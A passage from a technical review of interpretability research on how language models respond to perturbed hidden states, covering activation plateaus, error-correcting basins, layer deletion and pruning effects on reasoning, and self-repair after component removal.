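Larger models also had steeper curves, but this comparison doesn't fully separate size from depth. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32, so the patched state passes through about twice as many layers in the larger model. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so they are the better pair for isolating the effect of size.

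Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as an exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) has since reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, measured at the second-to-last layer because the last one is known to behave atypically. Janiak and colleagues measured after the last layer. Luick saw drift rise sharply in the last two layers of Gemma-2-2B, so one possible explanation for the differing results is that plateaus form in Gemma and then become less visible at the very end. Measuring one Gemma model at both layers would settle this.

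### Where plateaus form

Experiments published in October 2025 tracked the plateaus across the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. The researchers first patched at an early layer and recorded the curve at every later one. Each successive layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little steeper.

They then recorded at the last layer and varied where they patched. Earlier patches gave flatter plateaus. When they moved both the patching and recording points but kept the number of layers between them fixed, plateaus appeared at every depth, but early layers sharpened them more than late ones did. Nonaka (2026) draws the same conclusion from these experiments in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, that plateaus become more pronounced as the number of layers between the two points increases.

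Small reductions repeated throughout the network compound, so they can produce a flat curve at the output even if the last third of the layers has no special role.

This affects any inference from an early patch, because a state patched after layer 1 may have almost returned to its original course by the middle of the network. The late layers then only pass on what they receive. Of the depth experiments, the one with a fixed number of layers gives the most direct evidence about late-layer stability. Late layers help to form plateaus, but less than early layers do.

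To find which component causes the plateaus, the researchers froze either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average over all interpolation steps. Freezing the attention outputs changed the curves little, while freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm produced almost the same curves. Plateaus therefore do not require normalization, although it may contribute to them in models that have it.

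The MLP Jacobians are consistent with this. Their Frobenius norm peaks where the curve is steepest, and more neurons' outputs change sign there. An MLP that responds weakly around one state and strongly around another could produce both parts of the curve. But the norm does not measure whether the MLP's response opposes a displacement, which contraction requires.

### Random directions and directions toward real states

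Heimersheim and Mendel's second prediction was that the output would change sooner when they moved a state toward another real state than toward a random vector. The first measurements matched this prediction, but Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the comparison.

The direction from a state x to a target y is y − x, so a step along it removes part of x as well as adding part of y. Lee and Heimersheim built directions that exclude x by subtracting one unrelated state from another. They perturbed the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens. Directions that contained −x changed the output more, whether the targets were real states or random vectors with matching statistics. Without −x, the gap between real and random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post saying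 he is less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

Completely random directions, which favor no dimension over another, still had less effect than random directions with the covariance of real states. The model may make little use of some dimensions, which would explain the difference. If later layers used only 50 of the 768 dimensions, a completely random perturbation would have about 26 per cent of its length in those 50, and the rest of the perturbation could not affect the output even if no layer removed it.

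A flat output after a random perturbation is therefore weak evidence of contraction. If the output jumps early as an activation is moved toward one from another real text, the activation has left the region where the original prediction holds. This does not show that the model fails to correct errors, because a model that erased the difference between two real texts would give them the same prediction. Any contraction has to preserve the differences between texts that matter for the next token.

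### Synthetic states built from features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. If these latents are the model's features, a state assembled from them should have a plateau like a real state's. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested this after the first layer of GPT-2 small.

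They built one kind of synthetic state by replacing each active latent with another that is active about equally often. For a second, "structured" kind, they also preserved the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others. They then moved real states toward each kind and recorded the distance at which the final hidden state changed fastest.

| Target | Average perturbation length at the steepest change |
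|---|---|
| Another real state | 20.6 |
| Structured synthetic state | 21.7 |
| Simple synthetic state | 24.8 |
| Random vector with matching statistics | 26.2 |

The structured states come close to real ones, so the relations between latents matter as well as their number and strength. Each of the four directions is a target state minus the original state, and the targets lie at different distances from the original. The gaps between the rows therefore partly reflect how the researchers built the directions. When they scaled the steps to the distance of the target, the gap between the two kinds of synthetic state narrowed.

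Plateaus were harder to reproduce. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of state, moved it toward a random vector and recorded when the final state had shifted by 20. Plateaus were most pronounced for real states, less so for structured states and least for simple ones. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the difference between real and structured states. Having the right latents is apparently not enough to reproduce the plateaus of real states. This fits error correction if the latents are imperfect features, but it also fits a learned tolerance for the particular combinations that occur in real text.

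### Single features and mixtures

In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a more specific test than comparing features with random directions. They tested whether a perturbation along one feature ends the plateau sooner than an equally large perturbation that mixes two features. Their best candidates for features were "contrastive" directions, each the average difference across at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

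Let s₁ and s₂ be the perturbation sizes that end the plateau along each direction alone. A mixture with components x and y then ends it when

(x/s₁)^p + (y/s₂)^p = 1.

The exponent p measures how much more strongly the model responds to pure directions than to mixtures of them. If p is 2, only the overall size of the perturbation matters, once each direction has been scaled by its sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger than a pure perturbation to have the same effect.

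In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.28 for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for the three kinds of control, including differences between randomly paired texts. Contrastive directions in five other models also gave values above 2. Gradually rotating the directions toward random ones brought p back to 2.

The effect is consistent but small. An even mixture must be larger than a pure perturbation by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.05 for the median p of 2.3. With fully independent thresholds, the factor would be 1.41. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true exponent to be higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, but these fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about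 0.8 with the real ones.

The result supports the idea that the model responds to feature directions in some special way, which would not be expected if its robustness were purely random. It offers little support for the idea that the last layers play a special role, because the exponent stayed above 2 when the researchers measured at layers 30 and 35 of Gemma-2-9B instead of layer 40. They also note that plateaus might reflect general robustness, or a mechanism that returns states to the region where real states lie, rather than error correction between features.

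### When the output measure creates the plateau

Some output measures barely change even if no layer corrects the perturbation. When one token dominates, softmax probabilities can barely move even though the logits change. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and a perturbation lowers the first token's logit by 3.

| Logits before | Logits after | First token's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
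| 10 and 0 | 7 and 0 | 99.995% → 99.909% | 0.0007 |
| 1 and 0 | −2 and 0 | 73.1% → 11.9% | 1.0 |

The logits move by the same amount in both rows, but the KL divergence differs by a factor of about 1,400. Heimersheim and Mendel sometimes marked the end of a plateau at a KL divergence of 0.5. By that criterion, the first perturbation has no noticeable effect and the second goes far beyond the plateau. Models that are more confident in their predictions will look more stable when measured by KL divergence.

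KL divergence adds another flat stretch at the start of the curve, even in a linear network. It is zero without a perturbation and can never be negative, so for small perturbations it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the logits change in proportion to the perturbation, shrinking a small perturbation to a tenth of its size reduces the KL divergence to about a hundredth.

Neither effect explains the plateaus in hidden-state distance, because Janiak and colleagues measured that distance before the unembedding and softmax. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence obscures the structure of plateaus in GPT-2. In the discussion of the original post, Heimersheim reported that the difference between real and random directions disappeared when he and his colleagues perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd. The conversion of hidden states into probabilities had therefore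 not caused that difference.

### Stable regions need unstable boundaries

If a network F contracts perturbations inside several regions and keeps the regions apart, it has to expand perturbations somewhere between them. F maps the straight line from A in one region to B in another onto a path from F(A) to F(B), and this path is at least as long as the distance between its ends. If F(A) and F(B) are as far apart as A and B, any shrinking inside the regions requires stretching between them.

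In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of stretching in the hidden layers of image classifiers, where training magnified the areas around the boundaries between classes. They remark that such magnification is in some sense necessary for correct classification when distance is measured in the classifier's output.

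A toy network shows what this means for noise experiments. Suppose every layer applies the same update to a single number x:

x → x + 0.5(x − x³).

The states −1 and 1 are attractors, and 0 is the boundary between their basins. A layer stretches small distances between states by 50 per cent near 0 and shrinks them almost to nothing near 1. The distance between two states that start at 0.1 and 0.3, in the same basin, changes as follows.

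| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

A researcher would report expansion in the first three layers and strong contraction in the last few, although all layers are identical. Whether the distance grows or shrinks depends on where the states are. If the second state starts at −0.1 instead, the distance begins at the same 0.20 but ends at almost 2. Late layers can therefore contract one perturbation and preserve another of the same initial size, depending on whether the two states ended up in the same basin.

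### Basins in recent models

Nonaka defines a plateau as the connected set of states around a given state whose outputs stay within a chosen distance r of the original output. Every continuous network, including a random one, has such plateaus, so only their size and shape are informative. In January 2026, Nonaka's list of future experiments still included testing whether anything attracts nearby states as they pass through the layers.

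Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B around a circle, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The output changed slowly near real states and faster further away. On a circle through two real states, a region of fast change separated two basins of slow change. Pairs of synthetic states with matching statistics generally shared one basin.

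Barrier height distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, so 0.5 is chance. The contrast appeared only across several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama, and not within a single layer. This agrees with the gradual growth of plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

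Finlayson and colleagues call the basins "attracting", but their measure is relative, like the curves of Janiak and colleagues. Where the output moves slowly, nearby states spread less than states elsewhere on the circle. Contraction also requires the output to move more slowly than the input, and Finlayson and colleagues do not compare the two.

The basins affect the output. To make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese, the researchers added a vector to the hidden state at layer 16. They chose its strength separately for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighboring basin. On text from a source not used for tuning, 6.61 per cent of tokens were in a non-Chinese script, compared with 8.18 per cent for the best fixed strength.

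A second measure, the change in a state's length across each layer, shows how the effect varies with depth. Real states usually get moderately longer in each layer, while synthetic states often get shorter, which requires an update that points against them. After more layers, the synthetic states begin to grow like real ones. Finlayson and colleagues tested how well growth in a single layer distinguishes real states from random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

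| Model | Highest AUROC among the layers reported | AUROC at the last layer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 at layer 18 | 0.555 at layer 31 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 at layer 21 | 0.742 at layer 31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 at layer 26 | 0.478 at layer 36 |

The separation peaks between the middle and about three quarters of the way through each network, then weakens toward the end. In the last layers of Llama and Qwen, this measure is almost the same for real and synthetic states. The table reports growth in length, not distance from an unperturbed run, so it cannot show whether the last layers contract. To test that with patching, a researcher would have to interpolate at the start of the last third of the network and record absolute drift at every layer from there on.

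## Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

Deleting a layer also perturbs the hidden state, but the model's weights determine the perturbation, because the state loses the update that the layer would have added. Many models still make most of the same predictions afterward. The remaining layers may repair the damage, or there could be one of several simpler causes.

### The size of the perturbation

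Consider two neighboring layers with updates f₁ and f₂. If the state h enters the first of them, the intact model produces

h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h)).

Without layer 1, it produces h + f₂(h). Subtracting this from the intact state, and treating layer 2's response as linear, gives

f₁ + J₂f₁ = (I + J₂)f₁.

f₁ stands for f₁(h), and J₂ is the Jacobian of layer 2's update, without the identity matrix that the skip path adds. The first term is the missing update, and the second is the part of layer 2's update that depended on it.

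If the two layers trade places, the model produces h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h)). Both updates are still present, but layer 2 now runs without f₁ in its input, and layer 1 runs with f₂ in its input. The difference from the intact state is about

J₂f₁ − J₁f₂.

Suppose both updates have length 5 and neither Jacobian has a gain above 0.1. Deleting layer 1 then moves the state by about 5, or between 4.5 and 5.5 depending on how layer 2 responds. Swapping the layers moves it by at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Swapping therefore has about a fifth of the effect, even if no layer corrects for the change.

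A similar calculation applies to longer groups. If ten such layers run in reverse order, each of the 45 pairs contributes a difference of at most 1, so the state could move by up to 45. If these differences point in unrelated directions, the state moves by at most about 7. Deleting all ten layers moves it by about 16 if their updates also point in unrelated directions. The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the group grows, and it fails wherever an update is as long as the state it is added to.

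### Which layers a model can lose

Deletion tests on image classifiers predate those on transformers. As *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts, Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that networks with skip connections tolerate the loss of a layer, while networks without them do not. Without skip connections, each layer's output replaces its input, so removing a layer gives the next one a kind of vector it never received in training.

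The tuned-lens paper, which is mainly about a method for reading predictions from intermediate hidden states, repeated the test on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more detailed version in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted each layer in turn and, in a separate test, swapped each pair of neighboring layers. They ran each altered model on one million tokens of text and compared its predictions with those of the intact model. Their main results cover four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The study also includes three Phi models, and its latest version adds Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, bringing the total to 16 models with 12 to 48 layers.

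Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. In the middle of the network, swaps did less damage than deletions, as the derivation above predicts. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

The first and last layers are much more fragile than the middle ones. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a very large number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, apparently the Pythia ones, while the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed mostly the same.

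The size of each layer's update helps explain this pattern. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between a token's hidden states before and after each layer of Pythia-410M. The first and last layers rotated the state by almost 90 degrees, whereas most middle layers rotated it by roughly 25 degrees. Deleting a layer at either end therefore causes a much larger perturbation. Swapping such a layer with its neighbor is also more harmful, because the neighbor receives an unfamiliar input.

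The layers a model can best do without are thus mostly in the middle, and the last few are among the most sensitive to deletion. This doesn't refute the claim of late-layer stability, because deleting a layer tests how well the layers after it handle the damaged state. Deleting a middle layer therefore tests the late layers, but only the final normalization and the unembedding follow the last layer, so deleting that one tests no other layer.

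### Four stages of processing

Lad and colleagues propose that the uneven sensitivity reflects four stages of processing.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighboring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and interventions do great damage |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on the context | Probes for the meaning of a word become more accurate, but intermediate predictions remain uncertain |
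| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and predictions become more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help the prediction | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common, and MLP outputs become longer |

The third stage begins around the midpoint, and the fourth covers the last few layers. The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the fourth stage "residual calibration" instead. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can belong to more than one stage.

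Suppression neurons remove obsolete features, but they shrink a perturbation only if they subtract more of the disturbed feature in the perturbed run than in the unperturbed one.

To test the idea of sharpening, the researchers repeated each layer in a block once, so that layers 5 to 7 ran as 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. Repeating five layers in the second half of a model consistently made its predictions more certain. Models also did better on benchmarks when the repeated layers were at about 80 to 90 per cent of depth.

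This experiment comes close to the textbook setting of dynamical systems, in which the same map acts more than once. A layer that moved the state almost all the way to a fixed point would barely change it the second time. The greater certainty suggests that the repeated layers still made a noticeable change. A layer that halves the distance to a target on each pass could produce this result, but so could one that adds the same vector each time, so the result rules out only very strong contraction.

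### Removing many layers at once

If a model can do without any one of many layers, it may be able to do without several, which would reduce the compute needed to run it. Gromov and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov's team removed up to half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but performance on math fell.

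ShortGPT, a related method developed by Men and colleagues, scores each layer by the cosine similarity between its input and output, then removes the layers with the highest similarity. For example, a layer whose update is at a right angle to its input and a fifth as long has a similarity of 0.98. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* that ShortGPT keeps up to 85 per cent of a model's original accuracy after removing 20 to 30 per cent of the layers.

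This criterion selects layers whose updates barely change the direction of the hidden state. If the model still works without them, the main reason may be that the researcher chose layers whose removal is a small perturbation. The score also doesn't measure contraction, because it compares a layer's input with its output in a single run rather than comparing the outputs of two runs that started from different hidden states.

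In a group of studies that includes *Transformer Layers as Painters* by Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), researchers skipped and swapped layers and also ran several in parallel, so that each read the same hidden state and the model added up their updates. Csordás and colleagues write that these studies found models remarkably robust on most tasks, with math as the exception in every study.

Running layers in parallel removes only the interactions between them. In the example of ten layers with updates of length 5 and gains of 0.1, each layer would miss the updates from the earlier layers. The resulting changes in the layers' own updates would add up to at most 22.5, or about 3 if they point in unrelated directions. A model could therefore tolerate this change simply because its layers respond weakly to each other.

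### Which abilities disappear

The exception for math has turned out to be important. Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks depend only on which of a few fixed answers the model ranks highest, and a fairly large change in the hidden state may leave that ranking intact. Tests where the model must write out a solution are more demanding.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed single layers from 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Some layers were dispensable, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. Removing others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and HumanEval+, a programming test. The location of the layers that caused these drops differed between models and tasks. Summarization performance mostly remained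 stable.

To find out why, the researchers used simple arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and examined only the first token of the answer. Across 200 such problems, removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both accuracy and the probability of the correct token. This test involved no chain of reasoning in which errors could accumulate, so the model had lost some of its ability to calculate.

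Removing certain layers caused unbalanced parentheses in code. The clearest case was layer 23 of Qwen's 28, so a late layer can be essential for a specific skill. Without layer 24 of its 32, Mistral still solved the problems but kept producing rambling text after giving a valid answer.

These failures limit how much repair the later layers can be doing. If those layers returned the hidden state to its original course, they would restore every ability that depends on it, including arithmetic and parenthesis matching. To do so, they would have to reconstruct the missing update from other tokens and what remains in the residual stream, which is impossible if only the deleted layer computed the result. They might still correct other parts of the state, so the failures are evidence against full recovery but not against partial contraction.

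Retraining a model after deleting layers does not easily restore its full performance. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, then fine-tuned the remaining ones on answers written by the original model. In one version of Llama, performance on multiple-choice tests recovered to about 90 per cent of its original level, but performance on tasks that require generating text reached only 63.4 per cent.

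The researchers also fine-tuned all weights on GSM8K's training problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 before pruning, and Mistral reached 11.3, compared with 46.1. The researchers leave open the possibility of recovery because most of their experiments used limited data and a single GPU. However, a Llama model that had lost half its layers kept only about half of its GSM8K accuracy, even after training on roughly 94 billion more tokens and a final round of fine-tuning.

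#### Long chains of reasoning

Wang and colleagues removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that reason at length before answering, and measured whether accuracy still rose as the models used more tokens for thinking. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined only gradually as they removed layers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, fell to almost zero once 10 per cent of the layers were gone.

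The paper gives two different accounts of how removing a single layer affects Qwen3-8B. Its introduction describes a collapse on AIME, but in the main experiments the model still largely benefits from longer thinking after losing one layer, and the collapse comes when a second or third is removed. The paper's tests of sampling settings support the milder account. With one layer removed and 8,192 thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B still solved up to 47.8 per cent of the AIME problems, averaged over three pruning methods. The two accounts are based on different evaluation settings, which may explain why they disagree.

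The pruned models often repeated the same text in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. With one layer removed by ShortGPT, the share of looping answers rose from 10 to 40 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 30 to 83 per cent in s1.1-7B. With two layers removed, every answer from Qwen3-8B looped. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the verbatim loops but did not restore the original accuracy.

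The researchers also deleted each layer of s1.1-7B separately and found that almost all of them mattered on AIME. They highlight the last nine of the model's 28 layers. The test had only 30 problems, so small differences between layers could be due to chance. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, a single run has a standard error of about 9 points. Still, the general pattern contradicts the idea that late layers are dispensable.

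Small changes can compound over a long generation. Suppose a pruned model chooses the same token as the original 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step. The chance that 100 tokens in a row match is about 0.6 per cent. Many of the substitutions would be harmless, but each one becomes part of the input for all later tokens. Accuracy on long answers can therefore fall even if the later layers partly correct each hidden state.

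### How later layers respond to a missing update

Most deletion tests look only at the output. Csordás and colleagues also measured how skipping a layer changes the updates of the layers after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, they used the following procedure:

1. Run a math problem through the model and record the hidden states.
2. Run it again without layer s, passing that layer's input directly to the next one.
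3. For every later layer, subtract its update in the second run from its update in the first.
4. Divide the length of this difference by the length of the original update.
5. Take the largest value over all tokens and all problems.

A layer can change a perturbation only through the vector Δ, the difference in the third step, so no single layer can shrink absolute drift by more than the length of Δ.

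Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on them, even though Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest response rather than the average. The skipped late layers were still about as important for the model's predictions as earlier ones. The researchers conclude that the second half performs important but mostly independent computations, which refine the prediction for the current token.

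This is strong evidence against the idea that late layers quickly repair the loss of another late layer. To do so, they would have to change their own updates. Suppose the missing update has length 5 and each of the 20 layers that follow changes its update by 0.1. Even if all these changes directly offset the loss, they make up for at most 2 of the 5. Csordás and colleagues report the change for each pair of layers but do not add up the changes or measure their direction, so some slow correction remains possible.

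The experiment does not rule out that late layers correct other perturbations. Skipping an early layer produces a drift that many layers process before it reaches the last third. Late layers may respond to this drift more strongly, or in a different direction, than they do to a missing late update.

#### Effects on later tokens

In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to a random position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the computation for later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. It also changed the predictions for those tokens much less than skipping an early layer did.

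Part of this is due to the architecture. A missing update at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above. Ten layers remain after layer 70 of 80, and none remain after the last. But many layers remain after the midpoint, so the small effect of skipping a layer there suggests that later tokens depend little on these layers' output at earlier tokens.

This is compatible with the finding that deleting late layers damages long chains of reasoning, because Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed. During generation, a late layer influences which token the model chooses, and that token is then fed back in at the first layer. Deleting a late layer can therefore affect everything that follows, even if later tokens hardly read the late hidden states directly.

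Qwen 3 32B fits this pattern only partly. Its late layers also have weak effects on later tokens, but its early layers depend little on each other's results from previous tokens. The model seems to combine information from those tokens only at around layer 40, and its later layers are more important than its early ones.

Siji and colleagues repeated the test on 26 protein models, which process amino acids much as a language model processes words. Several do not predict tokens from left to right, so they have no "later" tokens. For these models, the researchers hid 15 per cent of the amino acids, skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on hidden positions elsewhere in the sequence.

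Skipping late layers again had little effect on the remaining computation. In the ESM2 family, the difference between early and late layers was visible at 35 million parameters, became clear at 150 million and grew with size up to 15 billion. In ESM3, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest. The models that do not process sequences from left to right also had a second region of weak effects near the beginning of the network. The general result therefore does not depend on human language or next-token prediction, but the location of the weakly connected layers varies.

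### Contraction and simpler explanations

A removable layer need not contract anything, and a layer can be impossible to remove because it contracts so strongly. If a single layer reduces the distance between the hidden state and some target from 1 to 0.0625, removing it leaves the distance at 1, so the model cannot do without it.

A network can tolerate the deletion of one of several mildly contracting layers. If four layers each halve the distance to the same target, starting from a distance of 1, together they leave 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, while any three of them leave 0.125. Deleting the first layer removes an update of length 0.5, and the other three shrink the resulting difference to 0.0625. Contraction can therefore make a network robust to deletion, but so can at least three other mechanisms.

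The simplest explanation for why deleting a layer has little effect is that the layer's update was small. Residual stream growth makes this more likely in later layers, because an update of a given length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. In the Pythia models, Liu and colleagues found that the average angle by which a middle layer turns the state is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Deleting a middle layer from a deeper model therefore causes a smaller perturbation.

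Csordás and colleagues found something similar by training linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. The experiment used only one pair of models.

Another possibility is that updates nearly commute. Each layer then writes almost the same vector whether or not its neighbor has run, so J₂f₁ and J₁f₂ are both small. This limits the damage from swaps but not from deletions, which still remove a layer's update. Near-commuting updates therefore help explain why swaps do less damage than deletions, but they are a weaker explanation for why models survive deletions.

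#### Ensembles of short paths

Lad and colleagues favor a third explanation, which goes back to Veit and colleagues' work on image classifiers. Every layer has a skip path, so information can pass through the layer or around it. A residual network therefore contains many routes of different lengths, and its output combines their contributions. If several routes support the same prediction, losing one does limited damage.

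A toy network with 32 linear layers, each with an update gain of 0.1, illustrates the idea. Every subset of layers forms a path, so there are about 4.3 billion paths. A path through k layers has a weight of 0.1ᵏ, and the weighted average path passes through about three layers. Deleting a layer interrupts half of all paths, but these account for 9 per cent of the total weight. The other layers do not compensate for the deletion.

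Liu and colleagues tested a version of this explanation, which they call ensemble averaging. They assume that many layers make similar contributions with different errors, and that adding the contributions averages the errors out. Under this assumption, the part of a model's loss that depends on depth should be inversely proportional to the number of layers. They fitted the formula

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

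to about 200 training results from the Chinchilla family of models. L is the loss, m the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the amount of training data and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent for depth came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, which is compatible with 1.

An exponent near 1 does not prove the ensemble explanation, because small networks that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate a smooth process also had an exponent near 1 early in training, although it later rose to 3. In Pythia-410M, however, the updates of neighboring layers were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth process. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that most layers act like members of an ensemble.

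Contraction at a fixed rate would produce a different loss curve from averaging. If every layer halved the remaining error, going from 12 to 24 layers would reduce the error about 4,000-fold, while averaging would halve the depth-dependent loss. But deeper models also make smaller updates. If each layer contracts the error less in deeper networks, the total contraction could stay about the same, and the loss curve would not show that contraction was occurring.

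The ensemble explanation also has to fit Lad and colleagues' finding that the outputs of neighboring MLPs in the second half of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL are almost at right angles to each other. They interpret this as specialization. Specialized layers can still work in parallel, but they are not interchangeable, so losing one may remove a particular skill, as with the unbalanced parentheses.

#### What would distinguish them

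The four explanations make the following predictions for a deletion or swap in the middle of a network.

| Explanation | Drift after a deletion | Effect of a swap | Updates of later layers after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small updates | Small from the start | Small | Hardly change |
| Near-commuting updates | About as long as the missing update | Small | Hardly change |
| Ensemble of short paths | A small share of the combined contributions | Small | Hardly change |
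| Several mildly contracting layers | Starts as long as the missing update, then shrinks | Small if the layers share a target | Change in a direction that opposes the drift |

Mild swaps can't distinguish the four explanations, since all four predict small effects. The last column is more useful, and there the results for the second half of Llama 3.1 70B fit the first three explanations better than the fourth.

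Lad and colleagues swapped two neighboring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, then compared each moved component's output with its own output in the intact model and with that of the component it replaced. The moved components generally produced nearly the same output as before, as expected if the layers' updates nearly commute. An exception was attention in the second half of Pythia, whose output depended more on where it sat in the layer order.

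The MLPs in the feature-engineering stage behaved more like contracting layers. Moving one of them a place earlier made its output resemble the displaced MLP's usual output more than its own. The four halving layers would do the same, since whichever runs first writes an update of 0.5. Two MLPs that respond to the same features could also produce this resemblance without moving the state toward any target. The effect appeared before the middle of the network and was stronger in Pythia than in GPT-2. In the second half, the moved MLPs still wrote their usual output, which no longer resembled that of the MLPs they displaced.

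## Compensation by later layers after a component is removed

Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. Removing one head usually perturbs the stream less than deleting a whole layer, and researchers can calculate how much the prediction should suffer if nothing else changes. When it suffers less than calculated, they call the effect self-repair. Much of this effect has a simpler cause than the network detecting damage and fixing it.

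### Direct effect and total effect

The final hidden state is the sum of everything that the components have written. A component that writes the vector o therefore adds a fixed amount to a token's logit, its direct effect:

direct effect = w · o / S.

Here w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, with the learned scale of the final normalization absorbed into it, and S is the number by which that normalization divides the hidden state. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher removes the component and lets all later layers run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

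self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect.

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1.2. Self-repair is then −1.2 − (−2.0) = 0.8 logits, which offsets 40 per cent of the lost direct contribution.

This measures drift along a single direction, w. Removing the head perturbs the stream by −o, and if S stays the same, self-repair is the part of the later layers' response that lies along w. Drift in the thousands of other directions may shrink or grow without affecting the result. The method also reveals little about early layers, because they have almost no direct effect and their outputs matter mainly through how later layers use them.

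### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this gap in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP with that component's output on other prompts. They then tracked the logit of the token the model originally ranked first.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18, which had supported the leading token. Attention in layer 20 then contributed much more to that token than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Several late MLPs, which they call "erasure" MLPs, lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, and these lowered it less after the removal.

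Together, the two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at middle layers, where they were strongest. Compensation tracked the direct effect most closely when the researchers removed layer 23, where the relationship explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from the erasing MLPs. Attention contributed more when the researchers removed earlier layers. The model was trained without dropout, so its backups can't have come from having parts randomly disabled during training.

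### Compensation by the final normalization

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole attention layers, and used ordinary text. In several model families, they found partial compensation for many heads in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the removal, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

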